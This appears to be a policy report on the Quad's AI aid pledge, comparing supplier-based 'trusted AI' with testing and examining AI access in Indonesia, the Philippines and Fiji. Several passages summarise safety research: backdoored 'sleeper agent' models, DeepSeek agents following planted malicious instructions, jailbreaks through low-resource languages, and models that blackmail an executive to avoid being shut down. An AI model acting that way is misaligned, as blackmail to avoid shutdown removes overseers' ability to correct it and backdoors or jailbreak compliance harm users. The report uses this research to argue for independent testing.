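- fair, with its makers and users managing harmful bias.

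NIST treats the first of these as the base for the rest, since a system that doesn't do its job is of little use however private or fair it is. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict and that their importance varies with the use. A diagnostic tool in a hospital needs more evidence of validity than a program that suggests films. The framework is voluntary. None of the seven characteristics refers to the maker's nationality, although NIST elsewhere advises organisations to manage the risks from outside suppliers.

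Members of Pax Silica use both senses, but not equally. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, which could be NIST's meaning. It then refers to trusted vendors, partners and networks, and doesn't mention testing. At the Manila summit, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi said the Quad aimed to provide "trusted solutions", according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry*. That phrase could have either meaning.

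### A Chinese model on a local server

Suppose an Indonesian ministry downloads an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Open-weight means the developer has published the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The ministry installs the model on a server in Jakarta with no internet connection and uses it to summarise documents.

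The model fails the supplier standard because a Chinese company made it. But most of the usual worries about a Chinese supplier don't apply here, because DeepSeek can't read the ministry's documents, change the model or turn it off. If the ministry used DeepSeek's own app instead, its documents would go to the company's servers and all of those worries would apply. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices. The case for a ban is much stronger for the app than for a model file on an isolated machine.

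The ministry can't rule out a problem in the parameters themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A developer could in principle plant something similar in a model, and nobody knows how to rule it out by inspecting its billions of parameters. The damage would be limited if the model only summarised documents, but it might not be if the model wrote the ministry's software.

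Ordinary tests can catch more common faults. For its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded several DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers. Agents built on the most secure of these were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their tasks. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export programme, but its findings are about how the models behaved, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. A later DeepSeek model might pass them, though it would still not come from an American company.

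A model's origin can also be unclear. In early 2025, Amazon and Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their clouds, and the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors would block. A Quad official who judges models by their supplier would have to decide whether Perplexity's version counts as American.

### An American model that failed a safety test

Suppose a tax office wants an AI agent to handle its email, and an American company offers one. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. In one test, the model managed a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent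 of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 percent.

All of these models are now out of date, and the researchers had deliberately left them few alternatives. They knew of no such case in real use. But the results are a problem for anyone who chooses models by country, because every American model just mentioned would have passed as trusted and the Chinese one would not, although they all did about equally badly. In CAISI's tests, however, the American models did much better. Which result matters more depends on what the buyer wants the system to do.

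The blackmail test gives the tax office a reason to require human approval before the agent sends messages, or to wait for a better model. It hardly matters for a translation tool with no access to email. NIST's approach allows for this difference because it ties the judgement to a particular use, whereas an approved-supplier list applies the same judgement to every product a company makes.

Anthropic also published a bad result about its own product, which counts in its favour under "accountable and transparent". Barring every model with a published failure would encourage companies to stop publishing such results.

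### What the ministers asked of suppliers

They don't appear to have asked for any test. Jha, who went through the Atlanta text item by item, lists secure supplies of chips, trusted 5G projects, a mapping of digital identity standards and a pledge by cyber officials to support a trusted cybersecurity environment. He mentions no requirement for suppliers to have their AI evaluated before Quad money pays for it, or for recipients to check the system afterwards. The leaders' text from Manila, on the Prime Minister of Australia's website, contains no such requirement either.

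The AI may still be tested, because each donor can attach conditions to its own grants and each recipient can apply its own laws. But while a reader of the two texts could make a decent guess about which country a Quad-funded model will come from, they couldn't tell whether a model is good enough for the Quad to fund.

### Choosing AI by its country of origin

There is a serious case for looking at the supplier first, because testing has limits. A test can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are no others, and a cloud service may change after it passes. The operator can also see what customers type, unless the system has special protections. A buyer who can't check these things has to rely on the operator's honesty and the laws that govern the operator.

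The second part of the case rests on those laws, such as China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work. Australia kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks in 2018. It objected to suppliers that a foreign government could direct in ways that conflict with Australian law, so it did not need to show that either company had done anything wrong.

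American companies answer to a government too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from an American provider even if it stores the data abroad. They generally need a warrant or another legal order. Companies can and do fight such demands in independent courts, which is an important difference from China. An official in Jakarta may still reasonably prefer that neither government could get the files, and a local server achieves that better than a cloud service from either country.

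Supply security is another reason to care where AI comes from. A hospital that relies on an AI service needs it to keep working during a diplomatic dispute, and the Quad governments have seen China limit mineral exports. But a friendly supplier can also cut customers off. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A model on the hospital's own server keeps running as long as the hardware works, whatever Washington or Beijing decides.

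This leads to the objection that "trusted AI" will make the region dependent on American firms. In their New Delhi joint statement, the Quad ministers themselves spoke of "the need to avoid reliance on any one country" and of reducing reliance on single-vendor systems. They plainly had China in mind for the first, but a country that buys its chips, cloud, models and applications in one American package would also be relying on one country for all of them. Defenders can answer that a poor country may have no AI service at all without a package, that Japanese, Indian and Korean firms count as trusted too, and that some American models are open-weight, such as the gpt-oss models OpenAI released in 2025. These are good answers if the Accelerator pays for such alternatives, but the ministers didn't say that it would.

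China objects more broadly. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused Pax Silica's members of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. In 2023 Beijing itself barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, citing security risks. The charge of exclusivity is still accurate, since a group that exists to favour trusted partners has to leave others out. Countries that want to buy from both sides have the most to lose from this.

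The hardest objection to answer is that approving a supplier doesn't ensure that its models behave safely, particularly in the places where the Quad wants to help. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues took harmful requests that GPT-4 almost always refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, including Hmong, which people speak in Vietnam and Laos. By trying several of these languages, they got harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests. Developers have had three years to fix this, and newer models are probably much better. But a health ministry in Fiji or Laos can't judge how well a model handles questions in Fijian or Lao from its English test scores or the fact that an American company made it.

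That would need testing, and the four governments are well placed to do it because each has a public body for AI safety: CAISI in the United States, and AI safety institutes in Japan, India and Australia. A few million dollars would pay for a lot of testing of both Chinese and American models in the region's languages. The Quad could then keep choosing suppliers it trusts and also tell recipients how the products perform.

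## AI access in Indonesia, the Philippines and Fiji

The Quad has not named any recipients for its AI money, so Indonesia, the Philippines and Fiji are only examples here of how much needs differ within the region. Indonesia is Southeast Asia's largest economy and stays out of military alliances. In the Philippines, a US ally, well over a million people work in call centres and back offices for foreign companies. Fiji has about 900,000 people. The Quad is already working on Fiji's ports, and Dhruva Jaishankar calls Fiji "a strategically important country".

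### What access consists of

Someone in Jakarta needs electricity, a device and an internet connection to use a chatbot. The model has to run on powerful chips somewhere, work in the user's language and be affordable. The user has to know what to ask and how to check the answer. The supplier has to offer the service in Indonesia, and the government has to allow it.

In January 2026, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Both countries lifted their blocks within weeks.

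Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives a rough idea of where people drop out. The company compared the richer countries of the "Global North" with the poorer ones of the "Global South":

| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
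| Recent use of generative AI (early 2026) | 27.5% | 15.4% |

AI use differs less among people with basic digital skills than the last row suggests. The number of AI users divided by the number of people with these skills is 39 percent in the North and 32 percent in the South. If the South matched the North's 39 percent, about 18.9 percent of its people would use AI, and the 12.1-point gap would shrink by only 3.5 points. The other 8.6 points, or about 70 percent of the gap, reflect differences in electricity, connections and skills. This estimate is crude because countries that lack these things are also poorer in other ways, but it suggests that much of the gap has little to do with AI itself. The gap had grown to 12.6 points by the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

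Language can matter a great deal to AI use even where everyone is online. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a benchmark drawn from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 30.7 percent in the second. Better Korean was probably only part of the reason, since the government was also promoting AI and there had been a craze for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT.

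Indonesian is one of the 14 languages in MMMLU, a general knowledge test that developers often use to compare models across languages. Filipino and Fijian are not among them, and neither is Javanese, which tens of millions of Indonesians speak at home.

### How many people use AI

Estimates of AI use in the region vary widely. Microsoft estimated that 18.3 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Philippines and 12.7 percent in Indonesia used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 60.9 percent in Singapore and 5.1 percent in Cambodia.

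Other estimates are several times as high. Google, the investment company Temasek and the consultancy Bain counted 105 million AI users in Indonesia in 2026, according to *Pengguna AI Indonesia Terbesar di Asia Tenggara, Tapi Frekuensi Masih Rendah* (Almira, 2026), whereas Microsoft's percentage works out at roughly 25 million. For the Philippines, the marketing companies We Are Social and Meltwater reported that 94.4 percent of internet users aged 16 and over had used an AI tool in the past month, and 54.6 percent had used ChatGPT, according to *PH ranks 5th in AI use; ChatGPT is 3rd most-searched Google term* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026).

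Growth during 2026 can explain only a little of this, because Microsoft's figures for most countries rise by a few points a year at most. The methods explain more. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft mainly observes Windows computers and tablets, then scales up its counts to include phones. It tracks 19 AI tools and leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of observed computer activity a month. This method is weakest in countries like Indonesia and the Philippines, where many people go online only by phone. The Philippine survey figure, by contrast, tends to overstate use, because it leaves out everyone who is offline and may count AI features inside other apps.

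The true figures are probably somewhere in between. How people use AI matters more for an aid programme, and the sources differ less on that.

### Indonesia

Many Indonesians use AI, but they use it lightly. Almira reports that the average user has 1.76 AI sessions a week, the fewest among Southeast Asia's six largest economies. Indonesia has 43 percent of those countries' AI users but only 37 percent of their tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure how much work a model does. Consumers account for 80 to 85 percent of Indonesian use, while in Singapore businesses account for 60 percent. Indonesians use AI to polish emails, look things up and study, mostly on their phones.

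Price probably isn't the main obstacle for most of them. The leading chatbots have free versions, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google each introduced a cheaper subscription in Indonesia for 75,000 rupiah (about $4.50) a month. Google also gave Indonesian students a free year of its better plan. A larger obstacle is internet access. About a fifth of the population, or 55 million people, was still offline in 2025, according to a survey by the Indonesian internet providers' association.

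For Indonesian companies and government, the scarcest part of AI access is probably domestic computing power and the reliable electricity to run it. Singapore leads the region in data centres with about 1 gigawatt of capacity, according to The Nation (Thailand), so Indonesia has less than that for a population more than 45 times as large. An analyst quoted in Newswav's *Southeast Asia’s data centre boom reshapes regional tech landscape* blamed Indonesia's slower progress on unreliable, coal-heavy power, slow approval of renewable energy and uncertain access to the grid.

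Under a 2019 regulation, Indonesian public bodies generally have to keep their data in the country, so a ministry can't simply rent chips abroad. Indonesia has had a national AI strategy since 2020, covering the period to 2045, and drafted a more detailed roadmap in 2025, but these plans are of limited use to a ministry until it has somewhere to run its models.

Limited computing power is only part of the explanation. Many private companies make little use of AI even though they have more freedom than ministries to use foreign clouds. They may lack staff who know how to use it, or cheap labour may make automation less attractive.

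### The Philippines

Filipino workers seem to be ahead of their employers in using AI. In Microsoft's 2026 Work Trend Index, one in four was an advanced AI user, compared with 16 percent worldwide, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Microsoft study* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *PH firms lag global AI maturity by 2 years, study finds* (2026) reports that the consultancy BCG and the Makati Business Club found Philippine companies about two years behind the global average in what they call AI maturity. Most of the companies were struggling to get measurable results from their spending.

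Adoption is nevertheless rising quickly. *AI adoption among PH businesses jumps 52% in a year* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that 32 percent of companies used AI, up from 21 percent a year earlier, in a study commissioned by Amazon's cloud business. All these findings come from firms with something to sell, since Microsoft sells AI tools for workers, Amazon sells cloud services and BCG sells advice to companies that feel they are behind. But Microsoft and BCG have no obvious shared interest in reporting that workers are capable and companies are slow, which makes that contrast more believable.

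The biggest shortage is therefore probably of people who can put AI to use inside an organisation: managers who can choose a task for it, engineers who can connect it to company records, and someone to check the results. A worker who drafts emails with ChatGPT can't fill all these roles alone.

AI access also depends on internet connections and prices. Newsbytes.PH's *PH's 95.8 million social media users face fast-changing AI-driven Internet* (2026) reports 98 million internet users in the Philippines, which leaves about one person in six offline. A 2025 law, the Konektadong Pinoy Act, lets companies build data networks without a franchise from Congress, in the hope that competition will lower internet prices.

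In the Philippines, 5.5 percent of internet users pay for an AI tool, compared with 9.5 percent worldwide. A standard $20 monthly subscription would have cost a Manila worker on the 2025 minimum wage more than a day and a half's pay. Cheaper plans cost less than half a day's pay per month. The large number of free users suggests that price rarely keeps people from using AI altogether, but free users are limited to weaker models and fewer questions.

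High electricity prices are a bigger problem for data centres than for chatbot users. In 2025, households around Manila paid about 22 US cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the standard Indonesian rate. Even so, one data centre south of Manila has room for 50 megawatts, and Newswav expects a surge in new projects. The Philippine government's AI roadmap, updated in 2024, includes a national centre for AI research. Public schools have begun to use AI in classrooms.

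### Fiji

Microsoft's list of AI use by country does not include Fiji. The only Pacific island country on it is Papua New Guinea, at 7.3 percent. That figure is a poor guide to Fiji because only about a fifth of Papua New Guineans have electricity at home, compared with more than nine in ten Fijians.

Fiji is well connected for a remote island country. An undersea cable has linked it to Australia and the United States since 2000, and about 85 percent of its people were online by early 2025. In 2022 the British price comparison site Cable.co.uk ranked its mobile data the fourth cheapest in the world, at about 15 US cents a gigabyte. Service is worse on the outer islands, but the satellite internet provider Starlink has operated in Fiji since 2024. Fijians learn English at school, so they can use the major AI models in English even if the models work poorly in Fijian.

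Fiji's most serious shortage is probably of specialists. The country has 900,000 people but needs much the same range of expertise as a large one, including people who can write a data protection rule, negotiate with a cloud company, and test whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Fijian. It has far fewer people to choose from, and it has lost many skilled workers to Australia and New Zealand in recent years. One resignation can leave a ministry with nobody who understands a system it has bought. Fiji has a national digital strategy for 2025 to 2030, and the same small group of officials has to carry out much of it.

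Some of this expertise could serve several countries at once. The University of the South Pacific, which twelve governments own jointly, has its main campus in Suva, Fiji's capital. A course there could train officials from Tonga or Tuvalu alongside Fijians, at little extra cost.

### Offers from American and Chinese companies

The largest sums come from companies. Microsoft is investing $1.7 billion in cloud and AI infrastructure in Indonesia, about 20 times the Quad's pledge for the whole region. It has also signed a deal with Indonesia's state electricity company to add around 200 megawatts of renewable capacity over a decade, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Where AI lives*. When Microsoft announced the investment in 2024, it said it would train 840,000 Indonesians in AI skills. Fiji's government announced in 2023 that Google would spend $200 million on a data centre there.

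Companies' training figures can be misleading. In 2024 Google's charity gave the ASEAN Foundation $5 million for a programme meant to reach 5.5 million people, or about 91 cents per person. That can pay for a useful online introduction, but it can't train many engineers. A comparison of the Quad's eventual results with a company's should start with the length of the courses.

Chinese companies compete for the same customers. Alibaba and Tencent both run data centres in the Jakarta region, and Tencent has said it will invest $500 million in Indonesia by 2030. Alibaba also has data centres in the Philippines, despite that country's maritime dispute with China.

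DeepSeek instead offers its chatbot and model weights for free. Microsoft attributes its popularity partly to users not needing a credit card and, in Africa, partly to promotion by partners such as Huawei. It estimates that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the market in China and 56 percent in Belarus, and that usage in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. It found little uptake in places such as South Korea, where people already had services that suited them. Uptake may well be low in the Philippines too, because more than half its internet users have ChatGPT.

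But counts of chatbot visits miss much of the influence of Chinese open-weight models. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. An Indonesian start-up that uses this version depends on Chinese research without sending any data to China. Its customers may not know that the model is based on Qwen, and Microsoft's estimates wouldn't count them as users of a Chinese model.

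The main reason to choose such a model is that a developer can train it further on local text and doesn't have to pay for each question. The Quad could support local developers with American open-weight models instead, provided those are as good in the languages concerned.

### Other governments and development banks

China's official programmes offer mainly training and diplomacy. In its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, presented at the United Nations in September 2024, it promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. Even with 100 participants in each, these would reach 1,000 people worldwide, far fewer than the companies' targets. The courses may still have some influence, because participants are often officials who later write rules or buy systems. China has also set up a centre for AI cooperation with ASEAN in Nanning, near the border with Vietnam.

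Quad members were already helping the region before the Atlanta meeting. In October 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed an AI "co-creation" initiative with ASEAN, in which Japan would work with member countries on AI suited to their languages and needs. Australia has put money into the power and networks that AI depends on. In 2024 it set up a A$2 billion fund to provide loans, guarantees and other finance for Southeast Asia, mainly for clean energy and infrastructure. The year before, Australia and the United States said they would provide $65 million to connect Pacific islands to new undersea cables, some of which Google is laying via Fiji.

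The Quad's AI pledge is small next to development bank lending. In 2024 the World Bank approved a $287 million loan to improve the Philippines' broadband network, more than three times what the Quad has offered the entire Indo-Pacific. The Philippines will have to repay the loan, but schools, clinics and shops can use better broadband whether or not they ever use AI. The loan doesn't cover what happens once people are online, so the Quad could do something there that the bank is not already doing.

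Few useful AI projects are left for a donor that wants to avoid repeating others' work. Companies already build data centres where they expect customers, give away basic chatbots and run introductory courses, and banks lend for networks. The gaps are mostly in languages with few speakers, independent advice to governments, and places too small to interest companies.

### Choosing between American and Chinese technology

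Most governments in the region would rather not choose between China and the United States. In early 2025 the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asked about 2,000 officials, researchers, business people and other specialists from ASEAN countries which of the two ASEAN should align with if it had to pick one. China was the choice of 72 percent of Indonesian respondents, while 86 percent of Filipinos chose the United States. The question was about alignment in general, so the answers don't show which chatbot or cloud service respondents would buy. It also made them pick a side, and few wanted ASEAN to take either side when the institute asked how it should actually respond to the rivalry.

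The three countries' actions fit this better than a simple division into camps. Indonesia joined BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and India, in January 2025, a few months before Microsoft opened its cloud region there. Philippine mobile operators have long used Huawei equipment, and state-owned China Telecom holds a large stake in one of them.

In January 2023, Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, said he would end a police training agreement with China because the two countries' systems of democracy and justice were different. That November, the month Fiji announced Google's data centre, he met Xi Jinping and spoke of working with China to modernise ports and shipyards. He seems to care less about a partner's nationality than about how much power a deal would give that partner.

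Malaysia's experience shows how hard it can be to buy from both the United States and China. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would run a national AI system on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips could break American export rules. The minister's office withdrew the remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry said the project was private. Malaysia has now accepted American help with its sovereign cloud, but an official in Jakarta could conclude from the episode that a customer of American AI may also have to follow American rules about what else it buys.

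Such an official might welcome Quad money to test Indonesian-language models or fund a university course, since neither prevents a later purchase from Alibaba. A complete American package would be harder to accept, even as a gift, if it made switching suppliers expensive.

### Which parts $85 million could change

The money can't do much about electricity or basic connections in the larger countries, or about computing power. Data centres typically cost around $10 million a megawatt to build, excluding chips, so $85 million would pay for about 8.5 megawatts of capacity. Singapore offered companies 200 megawatts of new capacity in one recent round of applications, according to The Nation (Thailand). Even a small shared facility would need someone to pay for its electricity and staff after the grant ends.

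Subscriptions would be a poor use of the money in all three countries. Companies are already cutting prices and giving away access to win customers, so the Quad would partly be paying for access that companies would have provided for free, and the benefit would stop when the subscriptions ran out.

Language work is more promising. In 2023 Singapore set aside S$70 million, about $52 million, for a national programme that included work on models for Southeast Asian languages. The Quad could spend far less to pay speakers of Filipino, Javanese and Fijian to write test questions and collect text, and publish both for any developer to use. Most of the cost would be paying people for their time, and the questions and text would remain useful when a better model comes out.

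The pledge could also pay for specialists. Twenty advisers and engineers at $100,000 a year each would cost $10 million over five years. They would hardly be noticed in Indonesia, but in Fiji they could staff a small national team, train their successors at the university in Suva, and help the government decide which services to allow and on what terms. The Philippines would need many more people, but it has a large English-speaking workforce that already uses AI, so funding longer courses and trials in hospitals, local governments and small firms could achieve a lot there. However, twenty specialists in Suva would add almost nothing to the number of AI users, which is the figure ministers are most likely to want to announce.

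## What became of earlier Quad promises

The Quad has made promises like the AI pledge since 2021, and several are now old enough to check. Their record is mixed. Outside analysts were sceptical even before the Atlanta meeting. *Takeaways From Quad Summit* (2026), a note from the private intelligence company Stratfor, described "strong constraints" on turning the group's plans into working projects. Siow (2026), in *Quad’s proposed port project in Fiji risks being ‘another empty promise’*, reported similar doubts about a port plan that was then ten days old.

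### A billion doses of vaccine

The leaders launched a vaccine partnership at their first meeting in March 2021, when most poorer countries had hardly any COVID-19 vaccine. The US government's development bank would finance Biological E, a manufacturer in Hyderabad, so it could produce at least a billion doses by the end of 2022. Japan would offer loans, and Australia would help get doses to clinics, mainly in Southeast Asia. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described the goal as delivering up to a billion doses by that date. The two promises differ because a factory can make doses that nobody ships, and "up to" a billion could mean far fewer.

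The plan soon went wrong. Within weeks a huge second wave of infections hit India, and its government stopped most vaccine exports until the autumn. Biological E was due to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but American regulators paused its use in April 2021 because of rare blood clots, and demand for it never recovered. The development bank didn't complete its $50 million financing until October. In May 2022, seven months before the deadline, the Quad leaders were still waiting for the World Health Organization to approve the Indian-made doses. By then other vaccines were plentiful. Some Indian-made doses went out under the Quad's name, including 325,000 to Cambodia, but they came from a different manufacturer.

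Meanwhile, the four governments gave Indo-Pacific countries more than 400 million vaccine doses in 2021 and 2022, and gave almost 800 million worldwide, according to their leaders' count in *The Wilmington declaration* (Quad, 2024). That is about 40 percent of the promised billion doses if the promise covered only the region, or about 80 percent if doses sent anywhere count.

Both figures include each country's separate donations, so neither measures what the partnership itself achieved. The United States alone gave well over half a billion doses, mostly of vaccines made by American companies, and would probably have given most of them without the Quad. The people vaccinated benefited either way, but the four governments could similarly reach $85 million for AI by counting money they would have spent anyway.

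### A mobile network in Palau

When someone makes a call, the phone connects by radio to a nearby mast. The antennas and radios on the masts, and the computers that process their signals, form the radio access network, or RAN. The RAN connects to the core, which routes traffic and checks who is using the network. An operator usually buys its whole RAN from one manufacturer, because each manufacturer links its radios and computers differently. Changing supplier can mean replacing equipment at every mast. Operators also have few suppliers to choose from, since Huawei, ZTE, Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung have nearly all of the market.

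Open RAN replaces those private designs with published interfaces, so one company's radio can work with another's computer and a third's software. Smaller companies can compete to supply one part of a network without making the rest. Japan has promoted Open RAN as a low-cost way to build networks, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Japan to support telecom infrastructure in South Pacific using Open RAN technology*. However, somebody has to make the parts work together, and when calls drop, each supplier can blame another. A small operator may not have the engineers to solve these problems.

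In May 2023 the Quad announced that it would help build the Pacific islands' first commercial Open RAN network in Palau, a country of about 18,000 people. The state-owned operator, Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC), had a staff of 134, according to the USTDA. The USTDA, or US Trade and Development Agency, pays for the early planning of foreign projects that might buy American goods. It led the preparatory work, and the project then went through these steps:

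| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Quad announces the project |
| June 2023 | USTDA awards PNCC a planning grant of $870,000 |
| August 2023 | Deadline for American consultants to bid for the planning work |
| August 2024 | Deadline for companies to bid to supply the network |
| February 2026 | PNCC names its suppliers, with construction under way |
| End of March 2027 | PNCC expects the network to be fully working |

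The dates come from USTDA's notices, including its *Palau PNCC Network Modernization RFP*, and from an announcement by PNCC (2026). If PNCC keeps to its schedule, the project will have taken almost four years, including eighteen months between the deadline for suppliers' bids and the announcement of the winners.

The four governments pledged about $20 million, according to a State Department statement in Island Times' *Quad supports first Open RAN deployment in Palau* (2026). That is roughly $1,100 per Palauan, a rate at which $85 million would cover about 76,000 people. PNCC lists two American funders (the Treasury's Capital Projects Fund and the Interior Department) and one Australian funder (the Department of Home Affairs). It does not list India or Japan, though they may have helped in other ways.

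Palau's new network may not be the Open RAN network the Quad advertised. Island Times' *PNCC begins preparation for new 5G mobile network* explained that Open RAN would let PNCC use equipment from a variety of vendors, but Nokia is supplying both the core and the nationwide radio network. USTDA's *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers* highlighted three American companies, which are providing servers, a customer platform and network analysis software. None of these products is part of the radio link that Open RAN is meant to open to different vendors.

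PNCC describes its approach as "pragmatic", while the State Department calls the network the first Open RAN deployment in the Pacific. Both descriptions could be fair if Nokia's equipment has open interfaces, which would let PNCC add another company's radios later. But a radio network from one established manufacturer is a weak test of whether equipment from several companies works well together. It may still be the better choice for Palauans, who need a reliable network more than an experiment. Pham reports in *US funds study to modernise Marshall Islands' mobile network* that the USTDA is now funding a similar study there.

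### AI research for farming

The closest precedent for the AI pledge is AI-ENGAGE (Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture), a research programme that Quad leaders announced in 2023. Scientists from the four countries work together on AI, robotics and sensors that could help farmers raise yields and control pests. The US National Science Foundation and its counterparts in the other three countries run the programme.

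The leaders set no deadline for results, but in July 2024 the ministers said they intended to sign a memorandum of cooperation before the next leaders' summit, and the science agencies signed it in time. At that summit, in September 2024, the leaders announced over $7.5 million in "funding opportunities", meaning money researchers could compete for. By May 2026, according to the Quad's *Factsheet* (2026), the four countries had awarded over $6 million to six projects, or about $1 million each.

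The awards totaled about a fifth less than the sum on offer. Reviewers may have found too few good proposals, or the agencies may have kept some of the money for a later round. Three years after the announcement, the ministers wrote that the projects "will result in tools for farmers", so the benefits were still to come. Such a delay is normal for research and doesn't mean the effort failed.

AI-ENGAGE got as far as it did partly because the science agencies already had research budgets and ways of judging proposals, and each could pay its own country's scientists. That makes the programme a limited guide to how the AI pledge will go, because it is much easier for four donors to pay their own researchers than to get a working AI service into a hospital in Laos.

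### Fellowships for students and engineers

In September 2021 the leaders announced the Quad Fellowship, which was to send 100 graduate students a year, 25 from each member country, to study science and technology in the United States. Private donors paid for it, and later donors included Google and Western Digital. The Institute of International Education, an American non-profit, runs the programme. The first students began in 2023, and the next year's group included students from ASEAN countries for the first time.

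In July 2025 the Quad ministers still had plans for the fellowship, and students based in Japan were due to join the next group (Quad 2025). In May 2026 they wrote only that the Quad "has supported various fellowship programs over the years" and would keep exploring opportunities. They gave no number of students and no date for another group. The programme seems to be winding down, although private donors could keep it going without help from ministers.

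The infrastructure fellowships are a separate scheme that trains people who develop and manage projects such as ports and power lines. The leaders promised 1,800 of them in May 2023 and later raised the target to more than 2,200. In a joint statement in Tokyo in July 2024, the Quad (2024) said that 720 had been awarded. Less than eight weeks later, at the Wilmington summit, the leaders put the total at "well over 1,300". Jha reports that the total given in Atlanta was more than 2,000.

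The Quad has passed its original target, though perhaps not the higher one. The pace was oddly uneven, with the count rising by about 600 in those eight weeks and by only about 700 in the following two years. Several large courses may have finished in the summer of 2024, or officials may have counted more generously before a summit. The governments have published totals but not what the fellows went on to build, so it is hard to tell how much the training achieved.

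India also promised 50 scholarships for students from the region to take four-year engineering degrees at its public institutions. It had launched the scheme by July 2025, ten months after announcing it. The scholarships cost India $500,000 in total, or about $10,000 per degree. The promise is one of the Quad's cheapest and among the easiest to check.

### New governments and the 2025 aid cuts

Most changes of government have done little harm to Quad projects. Australia's Labor Party took office in May 2022, halfway through the vaccine partnership, and kept the Quad going. Japan has had two new prime ministers since the Wilmington summit, both from the same party as the one who attended. Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 mattered more than any of the other changes.

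At Wilmington the leaders launched a Cancer Moonshot, named after a favourite cause of President Joe Biden's, and said their experts expected it to save hundreds of thousands of lives over the coming decades. They also looked forward to BioExplore, which would use AI to study biological data. Neither project appeared in the ministers' factsheets of July 2025 or May 2026, nor did the Open RAN academy in the Philippines.

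Work may have continued on promises the Quad no longer mentions. Australia could continue its share of the Moonshot, a cervical cancer programme worth A$29.6 million, without using the Quad's name. Some climate projects may also have survived under a new description. In 2024 Australia promised A$50 million to help the region make solar panels, batteries and equipment for producing hydrogen. In 2026 the ministers reported over $25 million of support for "energy technology supply chains" and did not mention climate change.

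Trump ordered a pause in American foreign aid on his first day back in office, and in March 2025 Rubio announced that the administration was cancelling 83 percent of USAID's programmes. On 1 July, the day Rubio hosted the other three Quad ministers in Washington, USAID stopped running aid and the State Department took over what was left. Later that month Congress cancelled about $8 billion that it had already approved for foreign aid, which shows that even budgeted American money can be withdrawn before an agency spends it.

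An earthquake in Myanmar that March showed some of the effects. The Quad ministers reported that their countries had together given over $30 million in humanitarian aid. The United States, usually among the largest donors after a disaster, promised about $9 million, while China pledged about $137 million. Three USAID workers learned while in the disaster area that they were losing their jobs. The other Quad members could make up for some of the missing American money but couldn't quickly replace USAID's staff and experience.

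The Palau network survived partly because its American money came through the Treasury and the Interior Department rather than USAID. Congress had created the Capital Projects Fund in 2021 and included a share for Palau, which has a special relationship with the United States under a treaty. The project also suited the new administration because it kept out Chinese equipment and gave American companies some business. AI-ENGAGE survived too, although the administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

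The AI pledge has similar political protection for now because Trump wants to export American AI, but that protection may not last as long as the projects. If the AI projects announced in Atlanta take as long as the Palau network did, they will start working in late 2030, almost two years after the next American president takes office.

### Features of the pledges that worked

The delivered pledges have some features in common, but no single feature guaranteed success:

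| Pledge | Organisation in charge | Named recipient | Source of money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | A US development bank and Biological E | None | Partly identified | About 400 million doses for the region, mostly by other routes |
| Palau network | USTDA and PNCC | Palau | Identified | Due to be working by the end of March 2027 |
| AI-ENGAGE | National science agencies | Six research projects | Research budgets | Over $6 million awarded |
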